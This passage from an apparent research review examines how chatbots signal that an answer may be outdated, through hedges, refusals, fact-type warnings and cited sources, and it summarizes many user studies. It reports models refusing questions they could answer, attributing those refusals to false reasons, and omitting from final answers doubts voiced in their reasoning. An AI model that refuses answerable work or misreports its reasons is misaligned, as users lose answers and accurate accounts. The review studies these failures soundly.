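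The figures also give a rough idea of how accurate warnings need to be. The first-person hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the engine was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when it was right, so it helps overall only if more than 3.0/(3.0 + 8.4), or 26%, of the hedged answers are wrong. For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 43%. Half of the hedged answers in the experiment were wrong, so both hedges raised accuracy overall. In the invented example, only 24 of 100 warnings were on outdated answers, so neither hedge would help overall. The margins of error are wide, and the calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, but it shows how a hedge that works in an experiment could do harm in a chatbot that is usually right.

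Steyvers and colleagues also found that wording matched to a model's confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared well-placed hedges with badly placed ones. The researchers showed 210 people recorded moves from a puzzle in which an AI had to pick the piece that a human partner described. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves. When the researchers added a precise description of the piece to every message and a hedge only to the wrong moves, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

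A real system has no list of its own mistakes. When Poelitz and colleagues instead placed hedges according to the model's uncertainty, people deferred to the hedges but made no better decisions. The model's uncertainty barely distinguished wrong moves from right ones, with an AUROC of about 0.55, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

More detailed information about uncertainty does not necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people answers to eight hard medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Some people saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw red shading behind each doubtful word. The shading made people agree with the model more often, possibly because they took the unshaded words as confirmed. Scores for each step led people to check less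 on the web, perhaps because they relied on the scores instead. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. In the car-buying experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, by contrast, colored numbers prompted useful follow-up questions, perhaps because people could easily see which figure to ask about again.

The second premise also fails if models seldom express doubt or if readers misunderstand it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. Readers may also disagree about what odds a phrase like "probably" or "I would guess" implies. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) criticizes an earlier method of turning such phrases into percentages because its developers had checked it on only 18 phrases. The paper offers a larger collection of hedges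 with people's ratings of how confident each one sounds. Developers could use these ratings to choose wording that matches the intended level of doubt.

### Declining to answer

A chatbot that is too unsure of an answer can decline to give one. This prevents the user from acting on an outdated answer, but people dislike it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated an AI's replies to 18 general questions. The AI declined none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. People were most satisfied with right answers, less with wrong ones and least with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones.

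Giving a reason for refusing, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when the AI refused twice. When it refused four times, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance. People also judged the AI's remaining answers no more accurate than those of an AI that never refused. A developer who trains a model on these satisfaction ratings would teach it to give an outdated answer rather than refuse.

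Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found that withholding advice on some questions can make some people more receptive to later advice. Their 455 participants made eight financial decisions, and for roughly half of them the AI withheld its advice on two of the first six. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two. Among those who rated their own financial skills highest, the rate was 53.3% if the AI had withheld advice earlier and 38.2% if it had not. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

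The two studies measured different things, but the instructions to participants may also matter. Wolczynski and colleagues told people beforehand that the AI would give advice only when it judged its input to be useful, and excluded anyone who misunderstood this. In fact, the AI withheld advice at random, and all the advice it gave was sound. So the self-rated experts became more willing to accept good advice. If some of the later advice had been outdated, this willingness could have hurt them.

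Models are also bad at choosing when to decline, including when the answer has changed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, including some whose correct answers had changed since the models' cutoffs. It counted a caveat as declining, so the results cover hedges as well as refusals. On the set that included the changed answers, models that answered more questions correctly tended to decline less often when they should have, so a more accurate model is not necessarily better at warning users that an answer may be outdated.

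Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made the problem worse. Two models with such training declined to answer 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. Their written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. A system prompt that listed when to decline made models do so more often when they should, without many more needless refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues consider this useful in practice but doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

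Models can also decline too readily. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that when "Unknown" was removed from the options, models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had previously declined. Guessing would give 50%. The paper treats the refusals as a bias, which is fair if a wrong answer is no worse than a missing one. But under the earlier scoring rule with a three-point penalty, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%, so declining these questions was the better choice on average.

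### Warnings based on the kind of fact

The main objection to hedging is that it depends on the model's own uncertainty, which Elbadry and colleagues found to be a poor guide to whether a fact has changed. If the model cannot detect which of its answers are outdated, hedging will do little to help, however well it is worded.

The chatbot's software can also decide when to add a warning without relying on the model's own uncertainty. It can use the formula 1 − exp(−*rt*) to estimate the probability that a fact has changed, based on how often that kind of fact changes (*r*) and the age of the model's knowledge (*t*). Suppose it adds a warning whenever this probability exceeds 26%, the rough threshold from the experiment by Kim and colleagues. For an office that people hold for four years on average, warnings would start about 15 months after the cutoff, even if the model was sure of the officeholder's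 name. For a capital city that moves once in 200 years, they would start after about 60 years. The programs trained by Zhang and Choi and by Pletenev and colleagues to recognize changeable facts could supply the estimates, though both make mistakes.

This method also lets the chatbot give a more useful warning than "I'm not sure". Suppose a user asks in May 2026 about a rate that the government revises each April, and the model's knowledge ends in January 2025. Two revisions have passed, so the old rate is very likely wrong. If the chatbot says "This rate is usually revised each April, and my information is from January 2025", the user learns why to doubt the answer and what to look up.

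People seem to want reasons of this kind. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), shift planners saw forecasts of staff absences along with their uncertainty. One planner asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Nine wanted more explanation, and one wondered why some days were more predictable than others. The study used forecasts rather than a chatbot's answers, and people who want a reason may not act on it. None of the user experiments described here tested giving a reason based on how often a fact changes.

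The reason given for uncertainty should come from a record of past changes, because a model's own explanation can be wrong. In the experiment with the "Unknown" option, the models' explanations attributed 95% to 100% of refusals to the question being unanswerable, although the models could answer many of these questions correctly when required to.

A warning based on the kind of fact cannot show which facts have changed. Eighteen months after the cutoff, 31 of 100 names of people holding offices with four-year terms would be out of date on average, but all 100 would carry the same warning. Raising the probability of change that triggers a warning would reduce false alarms but miss more outdated answers, and lowering it for important questions would do the opposite. If checking a deadline takes $2 worth of a voter's time and missing it costs the equivalent of $50, checking is worthwhile once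 the probability of a change exceeds 4%. A deadline that changes once in four years on average reaches that probability two months after the cutoff, so almost every answer about such deadlines would need a warning, and users might soon stop noticing it.

High stakes justify a search, and a good one would replace an uncertain answer with a current one. Warnings are most useful when the chatbot can't search or finds only old pages. For old pages, the warning should give their age instead of the model's training cutoff.

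## Citing sources

When a chatbot takes its answer from a web page, it can link to the page. The link helps users catch a wrong answer only if they open the page and it contradicts the answer, and they can tell how old the evidence is only if they see a date. But the link alone can make the answer look reliable, even when it gives users no useful information.

None of the user experiments below tested outdated answers. Their wrong answers were wrong for other reasons, and some experiments varied only the links.

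### Links that people rarely open

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it. Some participants got addresses from a Google search for the answer's text, while others got random addresses from earlier participants' questions.

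Ding and colleagues found that average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In their regression, the estimated increase in trust was 0.39 points for relevant citations and 0.13 for random ones. The increase for random citations could easily be chance, so the regression is only weak support for their conclusion that even random citations raised trust.

The design of the experiment is better evidence for their conclusion. Participants moved the mouse over a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%). For the other 90%, relevant and random citations looked alike, so any trust they added could not have come from the cited pages. The few checked answers can't explain the gap between relevant and random citations, because those with random citations would have had to lose nearly 3 points each, and they still averaged 7.55. The gap is probably mostly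 due to chance differences between the groups.

People trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't check. Ding and colleagues take this to mean that people check when they already have doubts. The experiment can't show that checking itself lowered trust. People who had looked at a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers significantly less.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) report a much larger experiment, with 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines. The text was the same for everyone, except for additions that varied between randomly chosen groups. Li and Aral measured trust as the average of five ratings from 1 to 7, for qualities such as accuracy and completeness.

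| Addition to the answer | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Colors marking doubtful statements | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Explanation of how the system works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

The effects of the explanation could be due to chance. For seven of the questions, Li and Aral also replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. This changed trust by only 0.02 points, which could also be due to chance. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each page, but Li and Aral found no sign that they noticed the bad ones. Li and Aral had to leave out the other two questions because Google's own answers misused their sources. The answer about vaccines recommended a booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, while the article it cited gave a much wider age range.

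An increase of 0.09 points is small, and few people would change their minds about a chatbot because of it. The direction of the effects may matter more to developers. A company that chose its design by how much users said they trusted the answers would keep the links and drop the colored warnings, even if the links were broken and the warnings were correct.

Li and Aral also write that highlighting lowers trust whether the system's confidence is high or low. Their experiment cannot show this, because no group saw the green marks for well-supported statements without also seeing the orange marks for doubtful ones. The loss of trust may have been justified, since the researchers put the orange marks on claims that other web pages contradicted.

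### Sources that contradict a wrong answer

Links look more useful in an experiment that measured people's choices. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 Americans eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search for themselves. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

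| | Neither | Links only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta right | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Theta wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong, although more than two thirds still accepted the wrong answers.

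Participants opened at least one link for 26% of the answers that had links, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37% of the time if they had opened a link, 24% if they had links but opened none, and 20% if there were no links. *Show me the evidence* (2026) suggests that, because participants opened so few links, the benefit may have come more from how credible the sources looked than from their content. But credible-looking sources should have made participants agree with the wrong answers more often, and they agreed less often.

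The clicks can account for a little over half of the improvement of about 8 points. People opened links for a quarter of the wrong answers that had them, and in those cases they did about 17 points better than without links, which adds about 4 points to the average. This estimate assumes that people who opened links would otherwise have done no better than the rest, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

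### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Kim and colleagues also found that links can improve people's opinion of a wrong answer while making them less likely to accept it. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised ratings of how well it had justified its answer from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, and people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.9 to 5.4. Researchers who had collected only these ratings would have concluded that links make wrong answers more convincing.

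The tasks also differed. Ding and colleagues, like Li and Aral, asked people only for their opinion of an answer. Theta's users had to choose an answer, and the links gave them a good way to find the mistake because the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. The experiments' results are therefore compatible. Links tend to make an answer look better, and they help people reject a wrong one mainly when the linked page contradicts it and they read the page.

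Few people seem to read the pages that chatbots cite. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several chatbots, found that people checked references most often with ChatGPT, where they hovered over them about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Satisfaction stayed high even with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

Chatbots could make checking easier by showing the evidence inside the answer. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people engaged more with sources when a dropdown button showed the evidence than when they had to follow a link to another site.

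A hedge might also prompt people to check. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot study in which people opened the source for 70% of the answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. When they checked, they accepted 58% of the answers whose source matched and 16% of those whose source was unrelated. However, the study had only six participants, and the published percentages imply that people accepted nearly all the unchecked answers with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a matching one. This is odd, because they could not have known which was which.

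### How often the page supports the claim

A user who opens a link may find that the page doesn't support the answer. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) found sourcing problems in 31% of chatbots' news answers in 2025, and other tests have found higher rates.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which Wu and colleagues tested seven language models. Between 50% and 90% of the models' answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The rate for whole answers is higher because most answers contain several statements. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, an answer with five statements would have an 83% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement.

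For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues collected Google's AI Overviews for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. A program compared each statement with the pages cited for it, and the researchers corrected the result for the program's errors. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

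About 9% of the Overviews cited no source. For the questions that the researchers considered riskiest, such as those about possible emergencies, the share was 18%.

Citing more often does not seem to make a chatbot more accurate. In a test of six models on news questions, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that GPT-5 included citations in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro included them in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. Six models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between citation rate and accuracy. Within a single system, Agnoli and colleagues found that an Overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its sources supported it.

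Invented references have become less of a problem. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), which asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for medical studies, found that completely fabricated references were rare and came only from Claude. Errors in the details of real references persisted. A chatbot can also link to a real, relevant source that its answer didn't come from. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* reports that van Dort and Heuss examined the inside of a model and found that whether it attached a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

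Users also see only some of the pages that a search returns. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in the conversations studied, ChatGPT cited 13% of the pages its searches found, Grok 2% and DeepSeek 34%. A newer page that contradicts the answer could be among the uncited pages without the user knowing.

These tests check whether the cited page supports the answer, so a citation passes when the chatbot accurately quotes an outdated page.

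### An accurate quotation from a superseded page

Suppose a chatbot in 2026 tells a voter that the witness for a Minnesota absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, and links to the state's official instructions from 2022. The chatbot quotes the instructions exactly, and the state is the right authority, but the rule applied only before 2024. A voter who opens the link will see the outdated answer confirmed, and may give up on voting by mail because no registered voter or notary is available.

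In the notation used earlier, the voter wants to know whether the answer *x* equals *a*(*q*, 2026), but the page shows only that it equals *a*(*q*, 2022). An example with made-up numbers shows how little this check is worth. Suppose that a user thinks an answer is 80% likely to be current, and that the linked page agrees with every current answer and with 90% of outdated ones. After finding that the page agrees, the user should be

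0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 82%

sure that the answer is current. If the danger were a fabricated answer instead, and the page agreed with only 10% of those, the same check would raise the figure from 80% to 98%. Opening the link is therefore a good defense against fabricated answers and a poor one against outdated answers that come from old pages.

Looking at more pages may not help much. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, and the sign of a correct answer they mentioned most was agreement between sources. If ten websites have copied the 2022 instructions, their agreement is hardly better evidence than the original page alone.

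*Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026), which links published answers about Vietnamese law to the provisions they cite, found that a third of the answers cite a law that is no longer in force. Some of those laws had already lost force when the answer appeared, but others were replaced later. The writers who cited laws that were replaced later made no mistake, but a chatbot makes one if it repeats their answers today without the dates.

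Three additions could help a voter spot the outdated Minnesota rule. The simplest is a visible date. With "Instructions from 2022" beside the link, the voter would know that the page is four years old, but not that the rule has changed.

A link to the state's live page on absentee voting would be better, because the state should update that page when the law changes. The voter could then see that the two pages differ. The link won't help if the state publishes each version at a new address and leaves the old version online.

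A notice of replacement, such as "This rule changed in 2024", is the clearest signal because the voter doesn't have to guess whether the page's age matters. But the state has to publish the notice, and the chatbot has to pass it on. A chatbot that quotes a sentence from the middle of a page can easily leave out a warning at the top.

### Letting software check for replacements

A second language model could check for superseded sources before the user sees the answer. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with 48 superseded documents from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. Each model reviewed answers that cited a document as current on a given date. The model was given the titles, dates and summaries of the old document and its successor, but the researchers had removed any sentence saying that one replaced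 the other.

When the models also had a correct record of replacements, they caught nearly every outdated citation. A simple lookup in the record would do the same. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each model caught.

| Model | Without a record | With the incomplete record |
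|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Every model did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The models also missed more replaced documents when the record contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded. Warning them that the record might be incomplete eliminated most of these extra misses for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, but it also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer one had amended but not replaced.

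The results without a record are probably better than a chatbot would achieve in practice, because the models had the newer document, whereas a chatbot may find only the old one. The models also seem to have treated close resemblance between two documents as a sign that one had replaced the other, since all the amended documents they wrongly flagged had nearly the same title as the newer one.

If a source has no notice saying it has been replaced, a chatbot should therefore treat its status as unknown instead of assuming it is still valid. If a chatbot started marking some sources as replaced, users might make the same mistake as the models and assume that every unmarked source was current.

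### Do models weigh sources well?

A chatbot that finds conflicting pages has to choose which to use. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested how much a source's reliability affects this choice. They asked 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, such as Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984. After each answer, they told the model what figure a news site gave, which was either correct or up to three times too high or too low, and asked again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in how reliable professional raters considered them.

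A site's reliability made almost no difference to how much the models changed their answers. When two sites gave equally accurate figures for the same question, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable site 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The size of the change had a correlation of about 0.03 with a site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 1 would be perfect.

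Newer models were better at rejecting false figures but not at weighing sources. GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92% of the time when a site contradicted it, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the two were about equally insensitive to reliability. When the researchers asked the models to rate a site's reliability before answering again, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the professional ones. However, this instruction raised the correlation between reliability and the change in the answer only to 0.09, so the models made little use of their own ratings.

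One objection is that a model could reasonably treat the attribution as doubtful, since a reliable newspaper is unlikely to print such a wrong figure. Ashkinaze and colleagues partly addressed this by telling two models that the figure came from a web search, and got similar results. They did not test a full search system, in which a search engine also affects which pages the model receives.

They also surveyed 299 American chatbot users, and about 83% said they would trust a chatbot less if they learned it did not give more weight to reliable sources. Users would rarely learn this, since a chatbot does not show how it weighed its sources. These answers also contrast with the high satisfaction people reported with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

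The experiment concerned false figures, often for a fixed past year. Weighing sources better would not necessarily prevent outdated answers. Minnesota's 2022 instructions, for example, come from the most reliable source on the state's voting rules. A model that ranked sources only by reliability would choose those instructions over a local news report that the law had changed.
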